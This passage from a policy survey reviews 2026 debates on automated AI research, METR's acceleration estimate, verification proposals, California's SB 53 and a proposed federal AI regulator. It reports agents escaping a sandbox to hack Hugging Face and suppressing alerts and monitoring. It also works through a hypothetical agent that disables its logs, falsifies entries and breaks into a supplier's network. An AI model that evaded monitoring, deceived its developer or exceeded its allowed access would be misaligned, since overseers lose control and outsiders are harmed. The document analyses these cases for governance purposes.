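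- **Explosion.** AI does a growing share of the research, each improvement speeds up the next, and productivity rises tenfold, then a hundredfold and beyond.
- **Fizzle.** AI does a growing share of the research, but the discoveries are too small to keep the process accelerating, and capabilities level off.
- **Bottleneck.** AI takes over some tasks, such as writing code, and the remaining tasks limit the overall speed.
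- **Expanding pie.** Progress may be rapid, but it keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

The bottleneck argument follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If AI makes four-fifths of the work ten times faster, a project that used to take 100 days takes 28, which is about 3.6 times faster. The unchanged part takes 20 of those days and the rest takes 8. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would take 20 days, so the gain could never exceed a factor of five. People who expect an explosion reply that AI will soon learn to do the remaining fifth.

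New data may not settle the dispute, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, some people took this as a sign of limited intelligence, while others blamed poor software and expected somebody to fix it soon. When AI takes over more research tasks, some see a step towards full automation, while others think companies are automating the tasks that are easy to specify and check, and will stall when those run out.

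Toner and colleagues still think better evidence would help. They rank research skills from engineering, through running experiments and having ideas, to setting the direction of a whole programme. The time models take to reach each level may indicate when they will reach the top, although in January 2026 Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for the upper two. Companies could also report how large a task they hand to AI and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. If their researchers kept having to take on new kinds of work, that would support the expanding pie view. Perhaps the most useful evidence would be performance on "messy" tasks, which have vague goals and results that are hard to score. If AI improved at these as quickly as at tidy ones, the bottleneck view would be much less convincing.

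Participants also disagreed about what would happen outside the companies. An AI that had automated AI research might quickly master medicine or manufacturing, or it might need large amounts of new data and slow trial and error in each field, which would give governments some time to respond.

### METR's evidence from Anthropic

The METR assessment that led the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts is also relevant to the question that Fist and colleagues left open in August. The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

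The estimate depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. The researchers were confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the acceleration, and they saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

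This is considerably better evidence than Fist and colleagues had, and it makes it hard to argue that AI has not yet sped up AI research. But it does not show which of CSET's pictures is right. The index mostly covers well-specified tasks, where sceptics also expect fast progress. And by Amdahl's law, AI could double the speed of research by doing half the work almost instantly and none of the rest. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine the matter much further.

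### Setting thresholds in advance

Fist and colleagues would make pacing conditional on thresholds. Experts would specify in advance which automated research is likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for it. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from that research to safety work, to strengthening society's defences, or to wider use of existing AI. Other research would continue, and AI might still improve much faster than it does today. People who doubt that automation will go far would give up little by accepting this scheme, since they don't expect any company to reach the thresholds.

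The thresholds that Fist and colleagues offer as illustrations include a certain rate of improvement, a practical attack on a major encryption system, an effective biological weapon that could be made below a certain cost, and a certain amount of damage from misaligned AI.

An invented case shows how the scheme might work. A company uses 60 per cent of its compute for research and 40 per cent for customers. An AI system that runs one of its research programmes with little supervision finds a practical way to break a widely used form of encryption. The company tells CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, whose staff reproduce the attack and confirm that it crosses a threshold in the guidelines. The company suspends the programme, which frees a third of its research compute, or 20 per cent of the total. It uses half of this to help banks and power companies replace the vulnerable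 encryption, and the other half to serve more customers. The programme's researchers work on better monitoring. Once the new encryption is in place and the monitoring passes its tests, the programme resumes.

The company might refuse. The Institute for Progress does not ask the government or companies to commit to the guidelines, and crossing a threshold would only trigger "consideration" of a response. Much of the guidelines' intended value is in having a plan for the day after a sudden jump in capabilities, which is also the purpose of RAND's exercises. A competitor a few months behind might find the same attack and say nothing. Another weakness is that the dangerous capability already exists by the time somebody crosses the encryption threshold.

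A threshold for the rate of progress would give earlier warning but is harder to apply, as Anthropic found with one of its own. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to research, provided AI is plausibly the cause. In August Anthropic said in a public document that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal opinion, concluded in November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 10 November the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold,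 citing what it expected from future models.

This threshold did not require Anthropic to give up any research. If it had, the company would have had a much stronger reason to treat 1.97 as below the threshold of two. A workable scheme would therefore need outside assessors and a rule for uncertain cases, such as acting when the upper end of the estimate crosses the threshold.

### Acting under uncertainty

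In their essay *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock (2026), the director and a senior research fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, make a bolder version of the argument behind this approach. They start from the possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, but a technology with large military uses will need some government oversight, and governments take years to build the capacity for it. Winter and Bullock therefore argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on becoming able to regulate well. They argue that this spending would be justified even if there were a 95 per cent chance of the money being wasted.

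This calculation could justify almost any measure with a small chance of helping, and a supporter of MIRI's treaty could use it too. Winter and Bullock reply that lost innovation is the downside that matters, and that restricting research in democracies might not reduce the risk of catastrophe if authoritarian states carried on. They also argue that new technologies have usually been good for society in the long run, though they admit this is a rough guide.

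Fist and colleagues are more selective. They call a measure low-regret if it meets five criteria:

- It targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and preferably speeds it up.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks never materialise.
- It does not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
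- It does not create a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse.

Keeping options open is most useful when the missing information arrives in time to act on it. CSET's participants doubted that it would, and METR's results mean there is less time to build institutions. As a partial remedy, Winter and Bullock suggest writing conditional rules into regulation now, to take effect when a specified event occurs. This would give thresholds like the institute's some legal force and require legislators to debate them before an emergency.

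### The 23 measures

The institute's recommendations fall into seven areas, and more than half of them concern verification or the American lead.

| Area | Measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency about automated research | 2 | Incident reports on models used only inside a company |
| Government capacity | 3 | More money and staff for CAISI |
| Risk management | 1 | CAISI guidelines with thresholds |
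| Verification technology | 6 | A consortium to build and test the tools |
| Resilience | 2 | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |
| Extending the US lead | 7 | Tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
| International cooperation | 2 | Guidelines developed jointly with China |

In this scheme, the more resilient society is to AI-enabled attacks, the more capable AI can become before anyone needs to slow it down.

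### Disclosure rules

The Institute for Progress asks companies to voluntarily publish how they divide their compute, how much research they delegate to AI and how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones. It wants Congress to protect whistleblowers and to require disclosure only of risk management, incidents and the documents that describe how a model should behave. Bills such as the FRONTIER Act already contain some of these duties. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would also cover an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate AI research. The institute says existing California and New York laws did not require OpenAI to disclose that its agents had escaped and hacked into other companies.

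The proposed legal duties satisfy the criteria fairly easily, since they cost little and would be useful against other AI risks. The voluntary part fits less well because it puts more open companies at a disadvantage. A company that publishes its figures helps its competitors and gives its critics material, while a secretive one loses nothing. Anthropic justified its redactions in the METR report by saying that the information could accelerate other developers.

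There are also arguments against mandatory reporting. Some of the CSET participants who had worked in government praised companies' willingness to share information informally. Toner and colleagues warn that strict requirements might lead companies to let lawyers decide what to reveal, and might write into law a list of indicators that soon becomes outdated. Winter and Bullock favour having companies publish harmless information and report sensitive details confidentially to a federal agency. They say an abandoned Biden administration proposal would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Confidential reporting seems to meet the institute's criteria better than its own voluntary scheme, provided the agency can keep secrets and has staff who understand the figures.

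### A larger CAISI

The Institute for Progress wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to have at least $84 million a year and a staff of 184. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, has suggested $50–100 million, so funding CAISI has support on the right. CAISI would have direct access to a senior official in the White House or cabinet and would place staff inside AI companies. It could also pay companies to do safety work, for example by subsidising compute for their alignment teams, and it would advise on export controls.

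The budget comes to about $457,000 per employee, which would also have to cover computing and contracts. Winter and Bullock note that private employers can pay many times a government salary, and that Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times as much funding as CAISI. They want more money and new hiring rules, including a reserve of outside experts the government could call on in an emergency. The Institute for Progress calls $84 million a minimum and says that managing a response to automated research would probably take much more.

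A larger CAISI would be useful even if AI never automated research, because the same staff could test models for cyber and biological risks. CAISI would have no power to forbid a model, but it could misuse its position. An agency that funds companies, works inside them and advises on where they may sell could favour one over another, or hesitate to criticise a programme it had paid for. Winter and Bullock generally propose oversight by Congress and the White House to prevent such abuses. This oversight has limits, as their own example shows: they think the Department of War abused its powers to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. Publishing CAISI's test methods and contracts would be an inexpensive additional safeguard.

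### A verification consortium

By an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on ways to verify how others use AI chips. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI and industry to lead an AI Verification Consortium that would set goals, fund teams, lend them hardware and eventually build a data centre whose work outsiders could check. It warns that without verification tools, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing".

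MIRI's researchers have also studied several of these methods, such as repeating samples of declared work. A newer idea is to use an AI system as an inspector. It would examine a rival's secret code, report only whether the rival had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. The rival would try to trick the inspector, so the institute would combine several methods and compare their results.

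It also proposes a contest to find the weaknesses. Each team would get a small cluster of AI chips and sign mock agreements with the others, for instance to run finished models but train no new ones. The organisers would award prizes for cheating without getting caught and for proving that another team had cheated. The contest would expose easy tricks before two governments came to depend on the tools, though it could not reproduce the efforts of a real intelligence service.

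The consortium is probably the best match for the criteria. It would not restrict anyone, and companies could use its work for other purposes, such as proving that they had not trained a model on dangerous virology data. Its main limitation is that it may not be able to verify the kind of pacing the institute proposes, which, like the AI Futures Project's fixed shares of compute, relies on telling safety research from the risky kind. The institute concedes in a footnote that a rule allowing certain training only if it is meant to improve alignment may be impossible to verify even in principle. Auditors inside one country could read a company's plans and interview its staff, but the United States and China would probably have to settle for cruder limits, such as a cap on all training.

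### Export controls and cooperation with China

The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much AI computing power as China, but that American companies have only about ten times as much available as Chinese companies. It blames the smaller lead on approved chip sales, smuggling, cloud services, and weak enforcement against chip factories that may be supplying Chinese front companies. According to the White House, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, then the best Chinese model, on advanced Nvidia chips accessed through cloud services in Thailand.

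The institute supports three bills. The MATCH Act would extend controls on an important type of chipmaking machine to all of China, the AI OVERWATCH Act would put export limits on the most advanced chips into law, and the Chip Security Act would require chips to report their location. The American lead in capabilities is about eight months. The institute thinks tighter hardware controls would add several months, and cites an industry estimate that stopping Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models would add another seven. Its best case is a lead of more than two years, which would require the hardware controls to add at least nine months, a high figure for "several".

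These controls are much harder to describe as low-regret. Chips are general-purpose, so a shortage would affect Chinese hospitals as well as AI laboratories. That conflicts with the aims of targeting only dangerous development and not slowing the spread of existing AI, unless those aims apply only to America and its friends. The institute also has to assume that the United States is more cautious than China. An official who wants to stay ahead of China anyway will have few regrets, and the institute adds that, while chips are scarce, each one sold to China is one fewer for American buyers. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding a race may regret the controls more.

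The institute hopes to combine the controls with diplomacy by having Washington use its talks with Beijing on AI risk, which began in September 2026, to develop common guidelines and discuss verification. It argues that a longer lead would let American companies use compute for safety without being overtaken, and would give American negotiators more leverage. Competition and cooperation can be pursued together, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on nuclear limits while competing in nearly everything else. The institute thinks training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold each year, so China will eventually have dangerous capabilities of its own even if America leads now, and the United States will need its cooperation.

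But the controls are useful as leverage only if they can be traded away, and none of the 23 measures offers to relax them if China accepts limits on its research. A government that expects to fall two years behind has good reason to steal models, build its own chip industry faster and distrust proposals to slow down. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* takes almost the opposite approach by offering China access to American research.

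Two of the seven measures to extend the American lead would provide more electricity and make data centres easier to build. Toner and colleagues expect that, once AI does most of the research, compute will largely determine how fast an organisation can improve its models. More American compute would therefore lengthen the lead but also add to the acceleration that the institute wants to prepare for. None of the 23 measures would oblige companies to spend the extra months on safety. Congress could add that condition, for example by giving faster permits only to companies that set aside part of the new capacity for safety research. This would also give American negotiators a safety measure to point to in talks with Beijing.

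## The Carnegie Endowment: company disclosure and government checks under California's SB 53

California already requires some of the disclosure that the Institute for Progress wants Congress to mandate. Its frontier AI law, SB 53, draws on a 2025 report that the Carnegie Endowment's then president helped to lead. The law reflects the report's recommendations after legislators and companies had bargained over them. In November 2026, Carnegie published advice on implementing the law.

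### The veto of SB 1047

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener on the largest AI models. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, keep the ability to shut it down completely, hire independent auditors every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the maximum fine for a first violation at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and at 30 per cent for later violations.

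Critics called the shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development, since a developer cannot recall copies of a model that anyone can download. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that it "could give the public a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. The same objection applies to the law he signed a year later, which also covers only expensive models.

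Newsom wanted rules based on an empirical study of where AI was heading, and asked three people to prepare one: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who then ran Carnegie and now works at Anthropic. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) in June 2025. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues wrote in a personal capacity and took no position on any particular bill. They warned that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and perhaps irreversible harm, but noted that experts disagree about how likely this is, and they gave no date for AGI. They counted history, modelling and simulation as evidence alongside observed harm, so a government that followed their advice would not have to wait for a disaster before acting.

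The working group's principle was "trust but verify". It argued that the state should build on companies' expertise, because they have most of the technical knowledge, but should also make them publish what they do and have an independent party check it. The group thought publication alone was insufficient, and cited the tobacco industry, which had distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. It therefore recommended protecting whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models, creating a system for reporting harmful events, and setting thresholds that officials could adapt as the technology changed.

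### What the law requires

Three weeks later Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53, until then a smaller bill, to include many of these ideas. His *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* credits the working group for the new provisions. Newsom signed the final version on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. This threshold is a hundred times the level at which MIRI's treaty would ban training, and about thirty times what DeepSeek-V3 used. Anyone who trains or starts training such a model is a frontier developer. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a large frontier developer and has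 more duties.

| Duty | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish a report with each new model | Basic facts | Basic facts and summaries of risk assessments |
| Send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use | No | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
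| Refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers | Yes | Yes, and provide an anonymous internal channel |
| Pay civil penalties | No | Up to $1 million per violation |

A smaller developer must therefore report an incident but faces no civil penalty under SB 53 if it doesn't.

The framework must explain how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risk, protects its unreleased models from theft, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. It must also cover models the company uses only internally, including the risk that one of them evades oversight. The company must review the framework every year and may change it at any time, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

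SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

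A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services. If it discovers an imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is hurt.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
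- A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is hurt.
- A model deceives its developer in order to defeat controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not apply if the developer was running a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

### An incident from discovery to penalty

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue uses a model above the compute threshold for its own programming work. On 2 March its engineers discover that an agent has been switching off its activity log and writing false entries to hide this. While unmonitored, the agent broke into a medical supplier's network and stopped it taking orders for two days. The supplier lost $40 million, but nobody was hurt.

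Nobody touched the model's weights, the damage is far below $1 billion, and the loss of control injured no one, so the incident could qualify only as deception. The agent deceived its developer during ordinary work, so the exception for tests does not apply, but the company still has to decide whether the episode shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Its lawyers could argue that it does, because an autonomous cyberattack is one of the three kinds of conduct in the definition of catastrophic risk, or that it does not, because this attack did only a twenty-fifth of the $1 billion in damage that would count as a catastrophe.

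If the company decides that the incident qualifies, it must file a report by 17 March. The report gives the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The Office of Emergency Services has to review the report and may pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. SB 53 does not let the office order the company to withdraw the agent. The report is exempt from public-records requests, so the public might learn of the incident only through the office's anonymised annual summary, which begins in 2027.

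If late supplies harmed a patient, the company would probably have to report a loss of control that caused bodily injury, whether or not the agent had deceived anyone. If the agent was still out of control and interfering with hospital equipment, the 24-hour deadline would apply.

If the company kept quiet, an engineer whose job is to manage such risks could tell the attorney general, and the company could not lawfully punish her for it. A programmer on another team would have to rely on California's older, more general whistleblower law. The attorney general could sue for a penalty of up to $1 million, which is 0.05 per cent of the company's revenue. The company decides what to promise in its framework. If it had promised to suspend any agent that tampered with its logs, leaving this one running would be a separate violation with its own penalty.

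### The law's first summer

The same gap appeared in real incidents in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that nobody had been hurt and adds that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. In fact, the law excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI might still have had no duty to report, because someone would have to show both deception and a material increase in catastrophic risk. The office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, considers it unclear whether any of the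 past year's incidents qualified.

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the same hack was reportable in Europe, though future incidents may not be. It seems obvious that a law meant to gather evidence should cover a hack that harms another company, and California's legislators could have included such hacks without regulating model training.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law by requiring companies to monitor models during training and testing and to tighten security throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that one expert suspects the costs would fall hardest on smaller competitors, which is the "regulatory moat" Frank warned about in 2023. OpenAI may want such a moat, but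 the proposal could still be sensible, particularly if the state applied it only to companies above the revenue threshold.

### Which recommendations became law

Publication of safety practices survived the legislative process best. The working group's idea of reporting harmful events also became law, but the law defines those events so narrowly that it apparently didn't cover the best-known incident of the year. The law's special whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility.

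Less of the "verify" half became law. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual independent audits from 2030, which California Assembly staff linked to the working group's advice, but legislators removed that requirement. A company now has to describe how it uses outside assessors, though it could presumably answer that it uses none. The law also doesn't give outside researchers the legal protection that the working group wanted.

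The final law keeps a weaker form of the working group's idea of adaptable thresholds. The same draft would have let the attorney general redefine which developers counted as large. Under the final law, the Department of Technology recommends changes every year, but only the legislature can make them. Another amendment strengthened the bill. The draft defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths, while a later analysis by California Assembly staff gave the figure as 50.

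### Carnegie's advice on implementation

Scott Singer of Carnegie was one of the California report's two lead writers. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, written soon after Newsom signed SB 53, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) called the law a blueprint for "evidence-generating" transparency. Singer then led a group of thirteen writers on a longer study, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November 2026. The group writes that once-hypothetical risks are now documented, since models have exploited unknown software flaws and entered outside databases. It expects such incidents to become more frequent and more serious. It wants California to get three early decisions right: which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how to sort the incident reports.

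It is hard to decide which developers the law should cover, because a threshold should be simple but also reflect how dangerous a model is. Developers know roughly how much computation they will use before they start, so a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations is easy to apply. But if algorithms improve threefold each year, as MIRI assumes, a developer could match a 10²⁶ model after two years with a ninth of the calculations and have no obligations under SB 53. The revenue test also means that a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell could train a frontier model without publishing a framework. SB 53 instructs the Department of Technology to favour definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. These aims are reasonable, but they count against thresholds based on a model's capabilities, which testers can measure only after training.

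SB 53 lists ten topics that a company's framework must cover but sets no minimum standard. A court could enforce a promise to give outside evaluators four weeks with every model before release, but the company could then be penalized if the evaluators got only three. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the company to promise less, such as "appropriate external testing," which is almost impossible to violate. California could counter this by specifying what a good framework contains, but the law might then lock in practices that soon go out of date.

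KQED cites the Future of Life Institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development at certain danger points. SB 53 would not stop a company from removing such a promise from its framework, but it would require the company to do so publicly and give its reasons.

The Office of Emergency Services, better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes, is responsible for sorting the reports. It must review every report from a developer and may review those from the public. Officials will have to identify the rare report that needs action within hours while tracking minor failures that together might reveal a trend. This may be manageable while so few events qualify. If legislators widen the definitions, the office could receive far more reports, and it would need staff who can tell a harmless software fault from an AI agent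 evading its monitors.

Ziosi and colleagues say that even with SB 53, California needs a stronger system of testing and assessment and a response to fully automated AI research. They say it must also make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

SB 53 addresses automated research only indirectly. A large developer has to describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use and send summaries of its assessments to the state. It does not have to reveal how much of its research AI is doing or whether progress is speeding up, and it does not have to slow down. METR could estimate the acceleration at Anthropic because the company gave it access, but another company could refuse.

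### Evidence first, or checks first?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a national standard. Companies must keep their commitments, but the state has no systematic way to find out whether they do. Enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions, so ARI expects it to reach only fairly egregious cases. The group also argues that a company could write a framework in which it in effect admits to doing almost nothing. SB 53 would not require a company to reduce a catastrophic risk it discovered in a model already on sale.

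ARI therefore wants a federal law with outside audits, standards set by an agency, authority to update the rules, and emergency powers. It thinks the authority to update matters more at the federal level, because California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, while Congress can take years to amend a law that everyone agrees is out of date.

Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 as a response to the evidence dilemma, the risk of acting either too early or too late. They argue that companies understand the technology best, so letting them design their own safety practices avoids writing today's methods into law. Legislators can then learn from the disclosures what works, and Congress can use the evidence from California. Ziosi and colleagues also say that government bodies have the power to verify what companies claim.

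ARI's account of that last point is closer to the statute. SB 53 does not provide for routine inspections or audits. Companies must keep the unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, which would help the attorney general in a lawsuit, but someone must first suspect a violation. The lack of checks is also a problem by Carnegie's own standard. If the law is meant to produce evidence, the state needs to know whether that evidence is true, as Carnegie's researchers argued when they cited the tobacco companies.

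ARI and Ziosi and colleagues disagree less than this suggests. ARI was judging SB 53 as a possible upper limit on regulation nationwide, while Ziosi and colleagues treat it as a first step and also want stronger outside assessment. They differ mainly over how much a government can safely demand before it has better evidence. Audits seem worth requiring early, since they would produce evidence without government deciding how companies build their models. But the audits that California's legislators removed from the bill would not have started until 2030, which is probably too late if AI is automating its own development in 2027 or 2028.

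### New York, Illinois and the first lawsuit

New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups them with California's because all three concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It considers mandatory transparency the right place to start. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also sees signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, citing New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's S.B. 315.

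The RAISE Act was considerably stricter than SB 53 when New York's legislature passed it in 2025. It would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, given them 72 hours to report an incident, and allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It would have applied to companies that spent at least $100 million on compute, including a well-funded start-up with no revenue. Governor Kathy Hochul could negotiate changes before signing, so these terms are better evidence of what legislators wanted than of companies' current duties.

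California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53, but on 16 November 2026 he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive promises about safety. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI replies that every major AI company has the same problem, and says it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

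Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. If he wins, the threat of such lawsuits may influence companies more than those penalties do. But a court case takes far longer than an incident report and may depend on facts that only the company knows.

Bonta also pointed to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. That case resembles SB 53's fourth kind of incident more closely than the Hugging Face hack does, because it happened outside a test. Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are confidential, so the public cannot easily find out whether OpenAI filed one.

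### The bills of December 2026

On 7 December 2026, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 to overhaul it. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reports that the bill would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, extend the law to more companies, require disclosure of incidents like those of the summer, and let a state agency shut down a model in an emergency. The shutdown power would supply part of the emergency response that ARI found missing. Wiener supports amending his law. Newsom's administration has recommended a "kill switch" and baseline safety standards, both of which were in the bill he vetoed, though Newsom still says the veto was right at the time.

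State senator Josh Becker's SB 27 addresses automated research. According to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), the bill would limit the share of compute that companies may use for AI research, set minimum spending on safety and security, and delay the use of new models for research. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities advance. This appears to be the bill described in CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026), which reports that Bonta helped introduce AI "speed limits".

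SB 27 closely resembles the measures that the AI Futures Project outlined in August. It would depend on audited compute figures, which SB 53 does not provide, and California would have to find and pay the auditors. Congress might also intervene first, since a federal discussion draft described in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) would override state laws on AI development for three years.

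## The Council on Foreign Relations: how to design a federal AI regulator

California's SB 53 leaves most of the checking to the companies. A federal law that went further would need an institution able to examine frontier models and independent enough for people to trust its verdicts. In July 2026 many people in Washington took an interest in copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. On 23 July the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign-policy think tank, published advice on how to do it. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, treats the choice of regulatory model as the easy part and concentrates on the details. Nguyen is a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency. Tabassi, who runs the AI initiative at Brookings, was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of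 Standards and Technology. Duffy works on digital policy at the Council.

### A FINRA for AI

FINRA is a private body that brokerage firms must join and pay for. It writes rules for them, checks that they comply and punishes them if they don't. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA and can change its rules. A firm that disputes a penalty can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Thomas (2026) explains in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Congress has set up similar bodies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

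Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an AI version on 14 July. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he writes that AGI, which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, is probably "only a few short years away". He says frontier models already pose challenges for cybersecurity, that nuclear and biological threats may soon follow, and that developers will later have to keep control of systems that improve themselves.

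His standards body would get most of its money from the industry, and its board would include independent technical experts. It would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier, whatever its country of origin. At first, companies would voluntarily submit these models for testing up to thirty days before release. Once the tests proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

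The idea gained support quickly, partly because the existing arrangement was improvised. Thomas recalls that the Commerce Department had imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model, and that the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Informal negotiations ended both restrictions. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the Hassabis plan and that even David Sacks, who generally opposes regulating technology, preferred it to direct federal control. The White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, with the SEC as supervisor. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of the year. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency like the aviation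 regulator, with the power to block a model from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

FINRA's own record is mixed. Kahn quotes a former head of enforcement there who thinks its fines are so low that some large firms would rather pay them than comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", it labelled none, which is a strikingly low number. A consultancy that advises securities lawyers, and so has an interest in finding bad brokers, thought at least 13 deserved the label.

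### The five unresolved questions

Nguyen and colleagues are concerned with whether the new body could test models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities and keep the public's trust, and they don't forecast AGI. They raise five questions about the body's design but don't regard any of them as a reason for delay.

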